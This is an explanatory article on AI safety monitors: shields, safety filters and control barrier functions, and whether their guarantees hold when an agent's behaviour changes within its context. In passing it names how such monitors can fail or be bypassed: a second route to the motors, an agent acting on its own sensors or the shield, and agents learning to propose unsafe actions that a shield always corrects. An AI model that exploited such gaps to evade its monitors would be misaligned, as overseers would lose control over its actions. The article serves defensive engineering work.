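# Which safety monitors keep their guarantees when an agent's behaviour changes within its context

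## Agents that change behaviour without changing weights

A safety monitor runs alongside an artificial agent and scores, flags or blocks what the agent does. Engineers attach monitors to robots, vehicles and language models that operate software. Most monitors come with some guarantee about the future, for instance that the agent will stay out of a forbidden state, or will enter it in fewer than one run in a thousand. If a guarantee depends on how the agent behaves, it can stop holding when that behaviour changes, even though nobody has retrained or altered the agent. A neural network whose weights haven't changed can act differently in the afternoon than it did in the morning, because by then it has more history to act on.

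### States, actions and failure

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, breaks an agent's activity into steps. At each step, the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Designers who care about harm often add a second number, called a cost. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

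Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review runtime safety methods in robotics in *The Safety Filter*. They put all unacceptable states into a failure set, but warn that a state outside this set can still be unsafe. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The actions available to the agent therefore determine whether it can still avoid failure from a given state, and if it can, its behaviour determines whether it does.

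### Acting on a growing record

An agent's policy normally changes because training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In-context reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour without changing the weights. The agent chooses actions by π(a | s, H), where s is the current state and H is the context, a record of its observations, actions and rewards so far, often across several episodes. Each step lengthens the record, and the next choice draws on the longer one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines the phenomenon as requiring the weights to be the same before and after every step, so all adaptation has to pass through the context. The context must also carry evidence that changes later decisions in a direction relevant to the task, so an ordinary prompt does not qualify.

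The idea predates its name. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on many randomly drawn tasks. The state carried over between episodes of the same task but was reset between tasks. Slow training thus stored a learning procedure in the weights, which the network used to learn each task quickly through changes in its activations. Some tasks were bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown chances of giving a reward. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned an average total reward of 83.5, against 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal in a closely related version of the problem. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins approximation, 438.9 against 463.7.

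Laskin, Wang and colleagues got a similar result by imitation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved each full learning history, including the poor early episodes. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next action from the history before it. Since the actions in those histories get better over time, a network that predicts them well has to reproduce the improvement. One of their environments, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts each episode in the centre, observes only its own coordinates, and earns a reward whenever it stands on the goal. It has to search until its context contains a rewarded visit, after which it can go straight to the goal. The same agent on the same square can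 therefore move one way in an early episode and another way in a later one.

Language-model agents can also be trained to learn within their context. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on five games and tested on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, with three attempts at each task and the full transcript kept in context. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter open model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper also sketches an office version, in which an agent tries out unfamiliar software tools in its first episode, corrects its errors in the second and uses what it has learned in the third. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that limits on harm have to hold while such an agent is still adapting,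 because it explores after deployment.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside these networks. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report the common hypothesis that the network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it computes an action. For the early systems, they mention a simpler hypothesis, that the network recognises which training task the current one resembles and acts as if it were doing that task. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, cast doubt on the role of reward. They gave a language model a memory of its earlier attempts and their scores. The model did better with the memory than without it on coding problems and simulated science tasks, and did nearly as well when the researchers inverted, randomised or removed the scores.

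In their closer look at the coding problems, the model without any memory reproduced the worst program from a set of ten earlier attempts in 0.7 per cent of samples. With all ten in its context, each labelled with its true score, it did so in 2.5 per cent. This suggests that a record of a bad action can make the action more likely even when the record marks it as bad, though the evidence about dangerous actions is thin because the rates are low and the programs were merely wrong. A monitor has to handle the changed behaviour whether the agent has learned from its rewards or only copied its past.

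### One map, shifting behaviour

An agent whose weights are frozen can still change its behaviour as its context grows. The weights fix a single function π(a | s, H), so the same state s and history H always give the same probabilities for each action a. But H grows over time. If H₁ is the agent's context on Monday and H₂ is its context on Friday, π(a | s, H₁) and π(a | s, H₂) can be quite different distributions over actions in the same state s. Researchers use the word "policy" both for the fixed function and for the behaviour it produces with the agent's current context. It is clearer to call the function the map and keep "policy" for the behaviour.

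A monitor that logs states and actions but ignores H can calculate how often the agent took each action in state s. That frequency is an average over the contexts the agent had during logging, and it applies to the next action only if the next context has the same effect as those did. More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimate of that average more precise, and the average may no longer describe the agent.

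Reading H removes this problem in principle, because the map from state and history to action stays fixed. But the history grows at every step, so no pair of state and history repeats within a deployment. The monitor therefore cannot count how often the agent took an action in a given situation and has to generalise from similar histories.

One would like to replace the history with a short summary, such as how often the agent tried each option and what it earned. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, provide some evidence against this. An ideal Bayesian reasoner facing a simple bandit problem would act the same way on any two records with the same such totals, for example when one is a reordering of the other. Their trained transformers failed statistical tests of this property in every bandit setting they tried, including cases where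 the networks earned about as much as a standard Bayesian strategy. (A statistical test can pick up small differences, so this does not mean that reordering the record overturns the agent's decisions.)

The context can also change for reasons that have little to do with new experience. Context windows are finite, and as Run and Ding describe, a separate process often selects which trajectories, demonstrations, retrieved memories or summaries reach the network. The agent can return to an old habit when a memory is retrieved, or lose a recent lesson when a memory is dropped, so its behaviour need not move in one direction and then settle.

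### A robot at a ledge

In an invented example, a robot works near a drop, and its world has three states: Back (a safe distance away), Edge and Fallen. Fallen is the only failure, and the robot cannot leave it.

| State | Action | What happens | Probability of the action early in the context | Probability later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | wait | stays at Back | left open | left open |
| Back | approach | moves to Edge | left open | left open |
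| Edge | retreat | returns to Back, surely | 1 | 0.2 |
| Edge | probe | Fallen with probability 0.5, otherwise Back | 0 | 0.8 |

Early in its context, the robot always retreats from Edge. Later it infers that probing earns a reward, and then it probes with probability 0.8. Since it had never probed before, the evidence must have come from elsewhere. For example, someone could have placed another robot's records in its context, in which successful probes earned a reward. The two right-hand columns belong to one map, because the weights have not changed.

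Early on, a visit to Edge carries no risk. Later, each visit ends in a fall with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the robot survives five visits with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Even if a log accurately records forty visits to Edge and forty retreats, the robot may be four times as likely to probe as to retreat on the forty-first. Such abrupt switches can be deliberate. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) built one into their training data by having agents imitate a teacher that searches until its first reward or first cost, depending on the task, and then exploits what it has found.

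### What a monitor can be

An engineer who wants to keep the robot out of Fallen has several kinds of monitor to choose from.

- A shield blocks or replaces actions, on the strength of a model of the environment and a written safety specification.
- Shields with a risk threshold tolerate a small chance of failure, such as the limits of 0.01 and 0.001 with which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an agent away from lava in a grid world.
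- A safety filter, the counterpart of the shield in control engineering, combines a check on each proposed action with a rule for intervening and a fallback policy, a separate, fixed behaviour that it can impose to keep the system safe.
- A permission check holds each call that an agent makes to a software tool against a set of rules.
- A safety critic is a learned estimate of how likely failure is, or how much cost will follow, after a given action in a given state.
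- A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of the agent's past conduct, which an alarm compares with what the agent is doing now.
- A policy-prediction monitor forecasts the agent's next actions and intervenes if the forecast looks bad.
- A trust score condenses the agent's record or estimated reliability into a number, and the agent gets more or less freedom accordingly.

### Replacing the policy

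*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls its method's guarantees "agnostic", within stated limits, to the agent's learning algorithm. To test whether a similar claim holds for a monitor, one can write out its guarantee with every assumption and replace the guarded policy, meaning the agent behaviour that the monitor watches or corrects, with an arbitrary one. The claim holds if the guarantee still follows.

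Two statements about the ledge show how the test works. "A robot at Back will not be in Fallen one step later" follows from the table's account of the environment alone, because waiting keeps the robot at Back and approaching takes it only to Edge. This guarantee is policy-independent, meaning it holds under any policy. "A robot at Edge will not be in Fallen one step later" is also true of the early robot, but only because that robot retreats. Under the later behaviour, the statement fails two times in five. This guarantee is policy-dependent, meaning it holds only while the guarded policy stays the same as, or close to, the one for which it was established. In a real monitor the dependence can be harder to spot, because it may sit in an average taken over the agent's own actions or in a data set collected while the agent was behaving in a particular way.

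This exercise changes only the guarded policy. The assumptions about the environment, the monitor and any fallback policy it uses stay the same. A guarantee can therefore pass and still be worthless in practice if the assumptions are wrong. For example, if the ground at Back could crumble, the first statement about the ledge would be false for every policy. The arbitrary policy must also be allowed to depend on the history, because a proof that covers only policies of the form π(a | s) excludes agents whose behaviour changes within their context.

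The test allows every policy, although a frozen network can produce only the behaviours that some context would bring out. A guarantee that covered those behaviours would be enough, but somebody would first have to know what they are. For the ledge robot, they fit in two columns of a table. No such table exists for a large network, and the experiments with tampered scores and reordered records suggest that a short one is unlikely, because an old failure can raise the chance of its own repetition and the order of the evidence alone can shift what the agent does. Allowing every policy avoids having to identify the behaviours, but some guarantees will fail the test although the agent would never have broken them.

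## How a shield is computed without the agent's policy

A shield's guarantee can be independent of the agent's policy because engineers compute the shield from an environment model and a safety specification alone. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed the method for reactive systems, which respond to a stream of inputs, and tried it on two hardware benchmarks. They expected it to scale because even a complex system tends to have few critical properties. Alshiekh and colleagues then adapted it to reinforcement learning. They represent the specification and the environment as separate finite automata, combine them into a game, and solve it by working backwards from failure.

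### A water tank and its two automata

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. The energy needed depends on the water level in a way the agent has to discover. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

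These are all safety specifications, which means that any violation shows up within a finite stretch of the record and nothing afterwards can repair it. Alshiekh and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The overflow rule is G(level < 100), and one half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

This formula means that a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more steps. A standard procedure turns such formulas into a specification automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the agent's action and a label describing the environment at each step. A violation sends the automaton to an error state. For the tank, the automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and how long it has been that way.

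The environment is also modelled by an automaton, called the abstraction. This simplified model must allow every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce, but it may also allow sequences that never happen. The tank's abstraction lets the level rise by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 litre a second while it is closed. It doesn't include probabilities or heating costs. Leaving out details that don't affect safety keeps the model small. In another experiment in the same paper, an agent learned the Atari game Seaquest from screen images, while its shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

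Both automata take an action as input and determine what may follow it, but neither contains the agent's policy or any information about which actions the agent prefers.

### From the automata to a game

Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every round, an environment player picks the next label and a system player picks an action. The system player loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. If the environment player picks a label that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the system player can no longer lose. The shield therefore only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction.

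The tank's game has 602 states, including one for all errors and one for all departures from the abstraction. That number would fit six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds) at each of a hundred water levels, plus those two states.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use a compact notation for games of this kind. They write T(s, a) for the set of states that can follow action a in state s. The system player picks a, and the environment player then picks any member of the set. Reinforcement learning would give each member a probability, but the game keeps only the list, so a fall that happens once in a million attempts counts as much as one that happens every other time. (Shields that permit a small risk put the probabilities back, and their guarantees are different.)

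The system player stands for any way of choosing actions and is not a model of the agent. Solving the game determines what the best possible choices could achieve against the worst possible environment, so the result is the same whether the agent is careful or reckless.

### Working backwards from failure

The computation starts with the set of failure states, D₀, and enlarges it round by round. A state joins the set if every available action has at least one possible successor that is already in it:

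Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state in Dᵢ}.

According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the set after i rounds contains the states from which the environment player can force a failure within i steps. The number of states is finite, so the set eventually stops growing. The states outside it then form the winning region W, from which some choice of actions avoids failure whatever the modelled environment does. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the total amount of computation is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

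The shield then permits an action in a state if all its modelled successors lie in the winning region:

permitted(s) = {a : T(s, a) ⊆ W}.

The shield's set of dangerous states stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes, because the computation considers every action. If an engineer checked only whether the actions a particular agent takes can lead into Dᵢ, the resulting set would describe that agent and would have to be recomputed whenever its behaviour changed.

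### Why the valve stays shut above 93 litres

Alshiekh and colleagues report that the tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The wear rule requires an open valve to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second may flow in and possibly nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can therefore reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which meets the specification's requirement that it stay below 100. From 94 it can reach 100, which violates that requirement.

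The backward computation gives the same number without anyone having to find the argument. If volume is measured in whole litres, the levels at which the system player can still prevent an overflow depend on how long the valve has been open.

| Valve | Highest level in the winning region | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| open for one second | 95 | two more seconds of inflow, up to 4 litres |
| open for two seconds | 97 | one more second of inflow, up to 2 litres |
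| open for three seconds or more | 99 | the valve may close at once |
| closed | 99 | the level cannot rise |

The state in which the valve has been open for two seconds at level 98 joins the dangerous set in the first round, because closing the valve would break the wear rule and leaving it open may overflow the tank. The state in which the valve has been open for one second at level 96 joins in the second round, because the level may be 98 a second later. If the valve is closed at level 94, the shield does not permit opening it, because the level may reach 96 after one second, which is dangerous. That state stays in the winning region, since the agent can leave the valve closed. At level 93, the shield permits opening because the level will be at most 95 after one second.

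The same reasoning gives a minimum level for closing the valve. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres may drain away. From level 4 at least 1 litre remains, but from level 3 the tank may run dry. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. It does so even when nobody is drawing water and closing early would be harmless, because the abstraction allows for the possibility that somebody is.

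### A list of actions or a correction

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a set of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is not permitted, replaces it with one that is. Cano and colleagues derive both from the same solution of the game, so the placement does not affect safety.

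An agent can use a list of permitted actions only if its algorithm accepts one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that several common algorithms have "masked" versions that do. Correcting the agent's actions requires less of the agent, because it works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield. It therefore suits an in-context learner with frozen weights. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that is permitted.

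If a shield has to replace the agent's choice, it can substitute any permitted action and the proof of safety still holds. Designers can therefore choose substitutes that reduce later corrections. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, for example, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) prefer actions that lead to states many steps from the nearest failure.

### The proof and the place where a policy might have been

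Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shields correct with an argument that comes down to six steps.

1. The system starts in the winning region W.
2. In every state of W, the permitted set contains at least one action. Otherwise the backward computation would have put the state in the dangerous set.
3. The action that reaches the environment belongs to the permitted set, because the agent picked it from the list or the shield substituted it.
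4. By the definition of the permitted set, every modelled successor of this action lies in W.
5. The real successor is one of the modelled successors, because the abstraction allows everything the environment can do. The system is therefore in W again, and the argument repeats from step 2.
6. W contains no failure state, so the system never reaches one.

The agent's choice enters the proof at step 3, which uses only the fact that the executed action is permitted. The agent may have chosen at random, followed a habit learned in earlier episodes, or tried to cause a failure. Replacing the guarded policy with an arbitrary one changes none of the six steps, so the guarantee does not depend on the policy.

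This also covers behaviour that depends on history. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines a policy as a function of the whole path of states and actions so far and states that "shields are independent of the policy played". In its framework, a shield that tolerates no risk makes every such policy safe. An in-context learner's context can also contain information that is not in the path, such as rewards, retrieved memories or another robot's records. The six steps cover this too, because none of them uses the information on which the agent based its choice.

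A shield may need memory, but only of the environment. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and in danger if it is moving fast, and its position alone does not distinguish the two cases. Cano and colleagues treat limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives as conditions on the most recent positions. They prove that storing k past states is enough for a shield to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, and that storing fewer is not enough in general. A shield that enforces a speed limit this way does so for every controller, however complicated the controller is inside.

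### The premises

None of the premises refers to the guarded policy, but they place strong requirements on the model and the installation. The most demanding is that the abstraction is sound, meaning that T(s, a) contains every state that can really follow. This must hold for all states and actions, including actions the agent has never taken, because a change in behaviour may lead the agent to take them. An abstraction estimated from past runs can easily fail this requirement. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model, and that a shield cannot protect against a danger the model leaves out.

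One way to make an abstraction sound is to have it assume worse conditions than the real system has. Cano Córdoba and colleagues built shields for cars in the driving simulator CARLA, whose physics is continuous, and gave their finite model more acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated cars had. Even so, some runs reached states in which the shield permitted no action. They attributed this to errors from dividing continuous quantities into steps. Such states should be impossible if all the premises hold, so the proof did not apply in those moments. The cars still never violated the specification, presumably because of the exaggerated margins.

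The labels also have to be correct. In the Seaquest experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues took depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator, so these values contained no sensor errors. A physical system depends on sensors, and a shield that keeps a car out of every state labelled "collision" will not protect a pedestrian whom the vision system fails to recognise.

Labels can also be correct but arrive late. In the model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step, so with a three-step delay the shield has to account for every position the pedestrian could have reached since the last observation. The shield stores the actions the agent has taken since that observation and permits only actions that are safe in every state that could have resulted. With the delay, the shielded car brakes earlier, and the time to compute the pedestrian shield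 rises from 0.8 seconds without delay to 119 seconds with a three-step delay. The shield uses the record of the agent's actions but makes no assumption about how the agent chose them.

The system must also start in the winning region. If it starts outside, or the region is empty, no shield can give the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues advise weakening the requirement in that case, where possible. They also recommend a predefined reaction, such as braking or landing, in case the system leaves the region while running. This may limit the damage, but the six steps do not show that it avoids failure.

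Every action has to pass through the shield. If a robot has a second route to its motors, such as a maintenance interface, it can fall off a ledge even though the shield checks every command on the main route. The game also has to treat inaction as an action, because the valve keeps its setting if the tank's agent misses its one-second deadline. Anything the agent could do to its sensors or to the shield itself must either appear in the model or be made physically impossible.

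Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent whose actions the shield corrects, and conclude that both require the shield to stay on after training. In the first, the agent receives a penalty for the unsafe action it proposed, but nothing ensures that it will stop proposing unsafe actions entirely. In the second, the agent receives the reward for the action the shield substituted, so it may learn to propose unsafe actions as part of an optimal policy, because the shield always replaces them.

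### How little a shield interferes

The construction produces a shield that blocks an action only when it has to. A shield that blocked everything except waiting would often be safe too, but it would be useless. Suppose the shield blocks action a in state s. Then some modelled successor s′ lies outside W, and from s′ the environment player can force a failure. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, where every sequence the abstraction allows has positive probability. In that environment, taking a leads to failure with positive probability, no matter what the agent does afterwards. Any shield meant to be correct in all environments the abstraction covers must therefore block a.

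How little a shield can interfere depends on the abstraction. A coarse model has larger sets of successors, so more actions have a possible successor outside the winning region, and the shield blocks them. The CARLA cars sometimes braked unnecessarily because their model exaggerated the physics. But *Towards Responsible AI* notes that the most permissive solution is unique for a given game, so two engineers who start from the same automata will compute the same sets of permitted actions even if they have different agents in mind.

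The shield assumes nothing about how the agent will behave, but it can still let the agent approach the ledge because it can intervene again at the next step. It permits a move towards danger as long as a safe continuation exists, and if the agent does not take one, the shield does so in its place. A monitor that could only veto the first move would need either a forecast of the agent's behaviour or a much stricter rule.

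### The ledge with a shield

The robot at the ledge makes a game small enough to solve by hand. The modelled successors are

- T(Back, wait) = {Back}
- T(Back, approach) = {Edge}
- T(Edge, retreat) = {Back}
- T(Edge, probe) = {Back, Fallen}

The dangerous set starts as {Fallen}. The computation does not add Edge, because retreating from Edge leads only to Back. It does not add Back either, so it stops after one round with W = {Back, Edge}. At Back, the shield permits waiting and approaching. At Edge, it permits retreating and blocks probing, since probing may lead to Fallen.

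If the premises hold, no visit to Edge ends in a fall with the shield in place, whether the robot follows its early behaviour, its later behaviour or any other policy. The engineer did not need either column of the policy table to work this out. The shield does depend on the model, however. If the robot could slip while retreating, T(Edge, retreat) would also contain Fallen. Edge would then be dangerous, the winning region would shrink to Back, and the shield would block approaching.

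The change in behaviour still affects how often the shield has to act. It never corrects the early robot, but it overrides the later one on four out of five visits to Edge. The robot's reward changes too, because it can no longer collect any reward that probing would have brought. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in the water tank they reached an optimal policy sooner. But a shield can also reduce an agent's reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a delivery drone that flew between two buildings when it had no shield. With a shield that allowed no risk of being blown into a wall, it learned to fly all the way round and received less reward.

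All of these agents learned by changing their weights. For an in-context learner, the corrections become part of the context, and their effect will depend on what the log contains. If the log includes the robot's request to probe and its safe arrival at Back, but omits the retreat that the shield substituted, the robot may conclude that probing is harmless and request it more often. The shield would block each request and keep the robot safe, but the robot's behaviour would not reliably indicate what it would do with the shield switched off.

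The shield also cannot ensure that the robot gets anything done. Suppose its task is to visit Edge at least once. This is a liveness property, because no finite record of waiting proves that the robot will never go, and safety games do not cover such properties. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can sometimes secure a liveness property just by keeping the goal within reach, under suitable assumptions about the agent, such as that it keeps trying a random action now and then. A robot that does so will eventually visit Edge, but one whose context has led it to wait may stay at Back for ever. The guarantee that the robot will visit Edge therefore depends on its policy, unlike the guarantee that it will never fall.

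## Safety filters and the one policy that must stay fixed

A computer can solve the games for the water tank and the ledge because each has a short list of states. A drone's position, speed and tilt vary continuously, and the work of covering them with a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the full computation at about six continuous variables. For larger systems, engineers usually don't try to find the whole winning region. They choose one policy, such as braking to a standstill, that keeps the system safe when it starts from certain states, and they leave the agent free as long as that policy would still work after its next action. The guarantee again depends on a policy, but it is the engineers' policy rather than the agent's.

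### A fallback, a check and a rule for intervening

These filters use very different mathematics, but Hsu and colleagues show that they share three parts. The first is the fallback policy, written β here to distinguish it from the agent's policy π. The second is a check, which assigns a number Δ(s, a) to each state s and proposed action a. The third is an intervention rule φ(s, a), which determines the action the machine executes. The next state is f(s, a, d), where d is a disturbance, such as wind, motor wear or modelling error, that may take any value in a known set D.

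Let Ω be the set of states from which β would keep the system out of failure for ever, whatever the disturbances. The parts form a safety filter if they meet two conditions:

1. If Δ(s, a) ≥ 0, then s is not a failure state and f(s, a, d) lies in Ω for every d in D.
2. If the fallback's own action passes the check in state s, then φ(s, a) passes it too, whatever action a the agent proposes.

By the paper's theorem, if the fallback's action passes the check in the starting state, the filtered system never fails, whatever the guarded policy is.

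The proof is easiest to follow for a filter that executes the agent's action if it passes the check and the fallback's action otherwise. If the system is in Ω and the agent's action passes, the first condition guarantees that the next state is also in Ω. If the action does not pass, the fallback acts, and the next state is again in Ω. If a disturbance could push the system out of Ω while the fallback was acting, later disturbances could defeat the fallback, so the original state would not have been in Ω. Ω contains no failure states, and the initial check ensures that the system starts there.

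As in the shield's proof, the agent's only role is to propose actions, and the argument holds for every proposal. The filter only has to keep the fallback usable, so the fallback may never have to act.

One of the paper's examples is a robot in a building it has not mapped. The robot takes an action only if it could still come to a stop afterwards within the space that its sensors have confirmed to be free. Otherwise it uses its fallback, which is to brake. The confirmed space only grows, so a stop that was possible at one moment remains possible later. This holds regardless of how the software decides where to go, provided that nothing in the building moves, the robot has an accurate estimate of its own position, and its sensors never report an occupied spot as free.

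### Reachability, barriers and backup plans

Three common kinds of filter fill these roles in different ways.

| Kind of filter | Fallback policy | An action passes if | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | the safest action in each state, taken from a solved game | the worst possible next state is still in the winning region | switch to the fallback |
| Control barrier function | the action that lowers a danger value fastest | the danger value does not rise too quickly | execute the closest action that passes |
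| Predictive safety filter | a plan that ends in a set of states known to be safe | such a plan can begin with it | execute the first step of the plan that begins closest to the agent's action |

Reachability analysis solves the same kind of game as a shield, but it keeps track of distance as well. Let h(s) be positive in failure states and negative elsewhere, for example minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of the game is the worst h that the system will ever reach if the fallback plays as well as possible and the disturbances as badly as possible:

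V\*(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ max_d V\*(f(s, a, d)) }.

The computation starts from h and works backwards until the values stop changing. The winning region is the set of states with V\*(s) ≤ 0. Like the shield, the filter overrides only actions that could take the system out of this region.

A control barrier function replaces V\* with a function B that engineers can design without solving the game. B must be positive in every failure state. In every state with B(s) ≤ 0, some available action must also satisfy

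dB/dt ≤ −α(B(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, B is well below zero, so the right-hand side is positive and B may rise. The limit gets tighter as B approaches zero, and at zero B may not rise at all. The system therefore cannot cross into the states where B is positive. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal.

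It is difficult to ensure that a suitable action is always available, because motors and brakes have limited strength. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an object that moves along a line towards a wall and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. A natural barrier limits its approach speed to a constant times its distance from the wall. If the constant is 1, the object may travel at 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but it would need 50 metres to stop. The only constant that gives a valid barrier is zero, which forbids the object to move towards the wall. Designers often ignore the limits on motors and brakes, and the barrier then loses its guarantee.

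Predictive safety filters look for a safe continuation while the system is running. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter searches at every step for a plan of N actions that stays within all limits and ends in a terminal set, where a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. It prefers a plan whose first action is close to the agent's proposal, executes that first action, and searches again. If it finds no plan, it searches for one that is a step shorter. That search must succeed, at least with a perfect model, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution.

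When the model is imperfect, the filter plans with extra margins. The paper proves that a filter with suitable margins keeps the system within its limits for all time with at least a chosen probability, if the model's errors are small enough and the first search succeeds. The probability comes from uncertainty about the system's physics and does not involve the agent's policy.

The paper tests the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm has to swing from hanging to upright, 180 degrees away, without going beyond 185 degrees. In the terminal set, the pendulum hangs almost still and the controller leaves the motor off, which is useless for the task but works as a backup. The algorithm got the pendulum upright after eight attempts without breaking a limit, whereas the same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that a filter is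 generally easier to find than a good policy for the task, because it only has to keep the system safe.

### How the value of one policy protects against another

So and colleagues found a way to build a barrier from any fixed policy, including one that is not especially safe. Suppose the system starts in state s and follows β for ever, passing through the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. The value of β is the worst h on this path:

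V(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ).

If V(s) ≤ 0, the system never fails when it follows β from s. The paper's first theorem states that V is a control barrier function for every choice of β. Without disturbances, the proof needs only two facts.

- V(s) is at least h(s), because the path includes its starting point. V is therefore positive in every failure state, as the definition of a barrier requires.
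- V never rises while the system follows β. The path from a later state is part of the path from s, so its worst point cannot be worse.

It follows that wherever V(s) ≤ 0, the action β(s) satisfies dV/dt ≤ 0 ≤ −α(V(s)), and a suitable action is always available. (V can have kinks where it has no ordinary derivative. The paper handles these with a generalised notion of a solution.)

The second theorem shows that a filter built from V keeps the system in the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0, whatever policy it guards. These are exactly the states from which β alone would have stayed safe. The filter can execute any action that meets the barrier condition, and β(s) is always one such action.

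V describes the future under a single policy, β, without averaging, and it changes if β changes. It can still support a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, because V(s) ≤ 0 proves that there is at least one safe way to continue from s. That continuation still exists when a different agent is acting, and the filter can impose it.

In the example of the robot at the ledge, let h be 1 in Fallen and −1 in the other two states, and let β be the robot's early behaviour, which always retreats from Edge. Then V is −1 at Back and at Edge. Probing could take the robot to Fallen, where V is 1, so the filter blocks probing, as the shield did. The robot's later behaviour therefore cannot cause a fall.

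An engineer could also use the same numbers as a forecast, judging a robot at Edge to be safe because V is −1 there and leaving it alone. That forecast is correct for the early robot, but the later one falls on two visits out of five. The filter can make the robot retreat, whereas the forecast depends on the robot retreating by itself. Many safety critics are forecasts of this kind.

A poor choice of β makes the filter less useful, but the guarantee still does not depend on the agent. Suppose β were the robot's later behaviour, in which it sometimes approaches the ledge. In the worst case, this policy would lead to a fall from both Back and Edge, so neither state would have V(s) ≤ 0. The theorem would still be true, but it would not guarantee safety from any state.

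So and colleagues enlarge the protected set by repeating the construction. They build a filter from the first policy, treat the filtered controller as the new β, and compute its value. In a simulation with two quadcopters, the original policy flew in circles and ignored a moving obstacle. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90 per cent lower than with the next best method. They also tested a filter on a simulated F-16 fighter jet, described by 16 variables, where the policy being guarded steered the jet nose-first into the ground. The filter protected a much larger set of states than the other methods did.

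### When the barrier is only an approximation

These results are not guarantees, because the theorem applies to the exact V and the experiments used neural networks trained to approximate it. Training adds another error. The obvious training target requires V at the start of a path to equal the larger of two numbers, the worst h along the path and V at its end. A network can satisfy this by giving every state the same large number. To prevent this, So and colleagues give less weight to the distant future, but the exact solution of the modified problem no longer meets the barrier condition. They reduce the modification to zero as training proceeds, and stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee until somebody has verified the trained network. An accurate model of the system's dynamics is also necessary.

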